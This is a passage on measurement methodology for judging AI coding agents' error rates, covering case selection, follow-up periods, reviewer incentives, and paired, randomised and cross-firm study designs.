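| What is counted? | Reverts | Reverts and corrections |
| Out of what? | AI-written backend changes | 475 requests |
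| Who selected the cases? | Engineers, who chose what to give an agent | The rule, which takes the next 475 |
| Who would notice a fault? | The engineer who shipped the change, or a customer | An engineer who reads the merged changes each week |
| Within what period? | Not stated | 28 days |
| Who is rewarded? | A company that wants AI to approve over half its changes | A team that wants a higher cap |

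The shop's count is better on selection and timing but not on rewards, because the team that wants the higher cap also decides what counts as an error. An engineer from another team could judge the doubtful cases.

The length of the follow-up period matters especially when two figures come from different organisations. Studies of agents' code have followed it for anywhere from three days to a year after merging. A three-day study would miss a fault in the shop's Christmas delivery dates unless someone made the change in December.

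For most teams, the soundest comparison is with their own earlier figures for the same task class, provided they kept the same definitions and checked that reviewers were still catching faults. Comparisons between groups can also work if the same check applies to both. Barrak and colleagues paired 2,645 pull requests by agents with human ones from the same project and period, then ran one automated detector over all of them to find six patterns that can waste cloud resources or make infrastructure harder to manage. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4% of pull requests, and people in 10.3%. The result doesn't depend on how carefully reviewers worked, but it covers only those six patterns, and the paired changes may have differed in difficulty.

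Assigning tasks at random is stronger still, because nobody chooses which tasks go to which group. The results can still be biased if people drop out or leave tasks unfinished. METR (2026) recruited 57 open-source developers and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. As agents became more popular, developers became harder to recruit and keep, and some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the completed ones understate its benefit.

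Comparisons between companies can be sound when researchers follow the same measures over time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. It compares each firm's changes after adoption with changes over the same period at firms at other stages, which removes fixed differences such as one company being stricter than another. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. The method assumes that firms would have followed similar trends without the tools. As with override rates, the results alone can't show whether more revisions mean worse code or closer reading.
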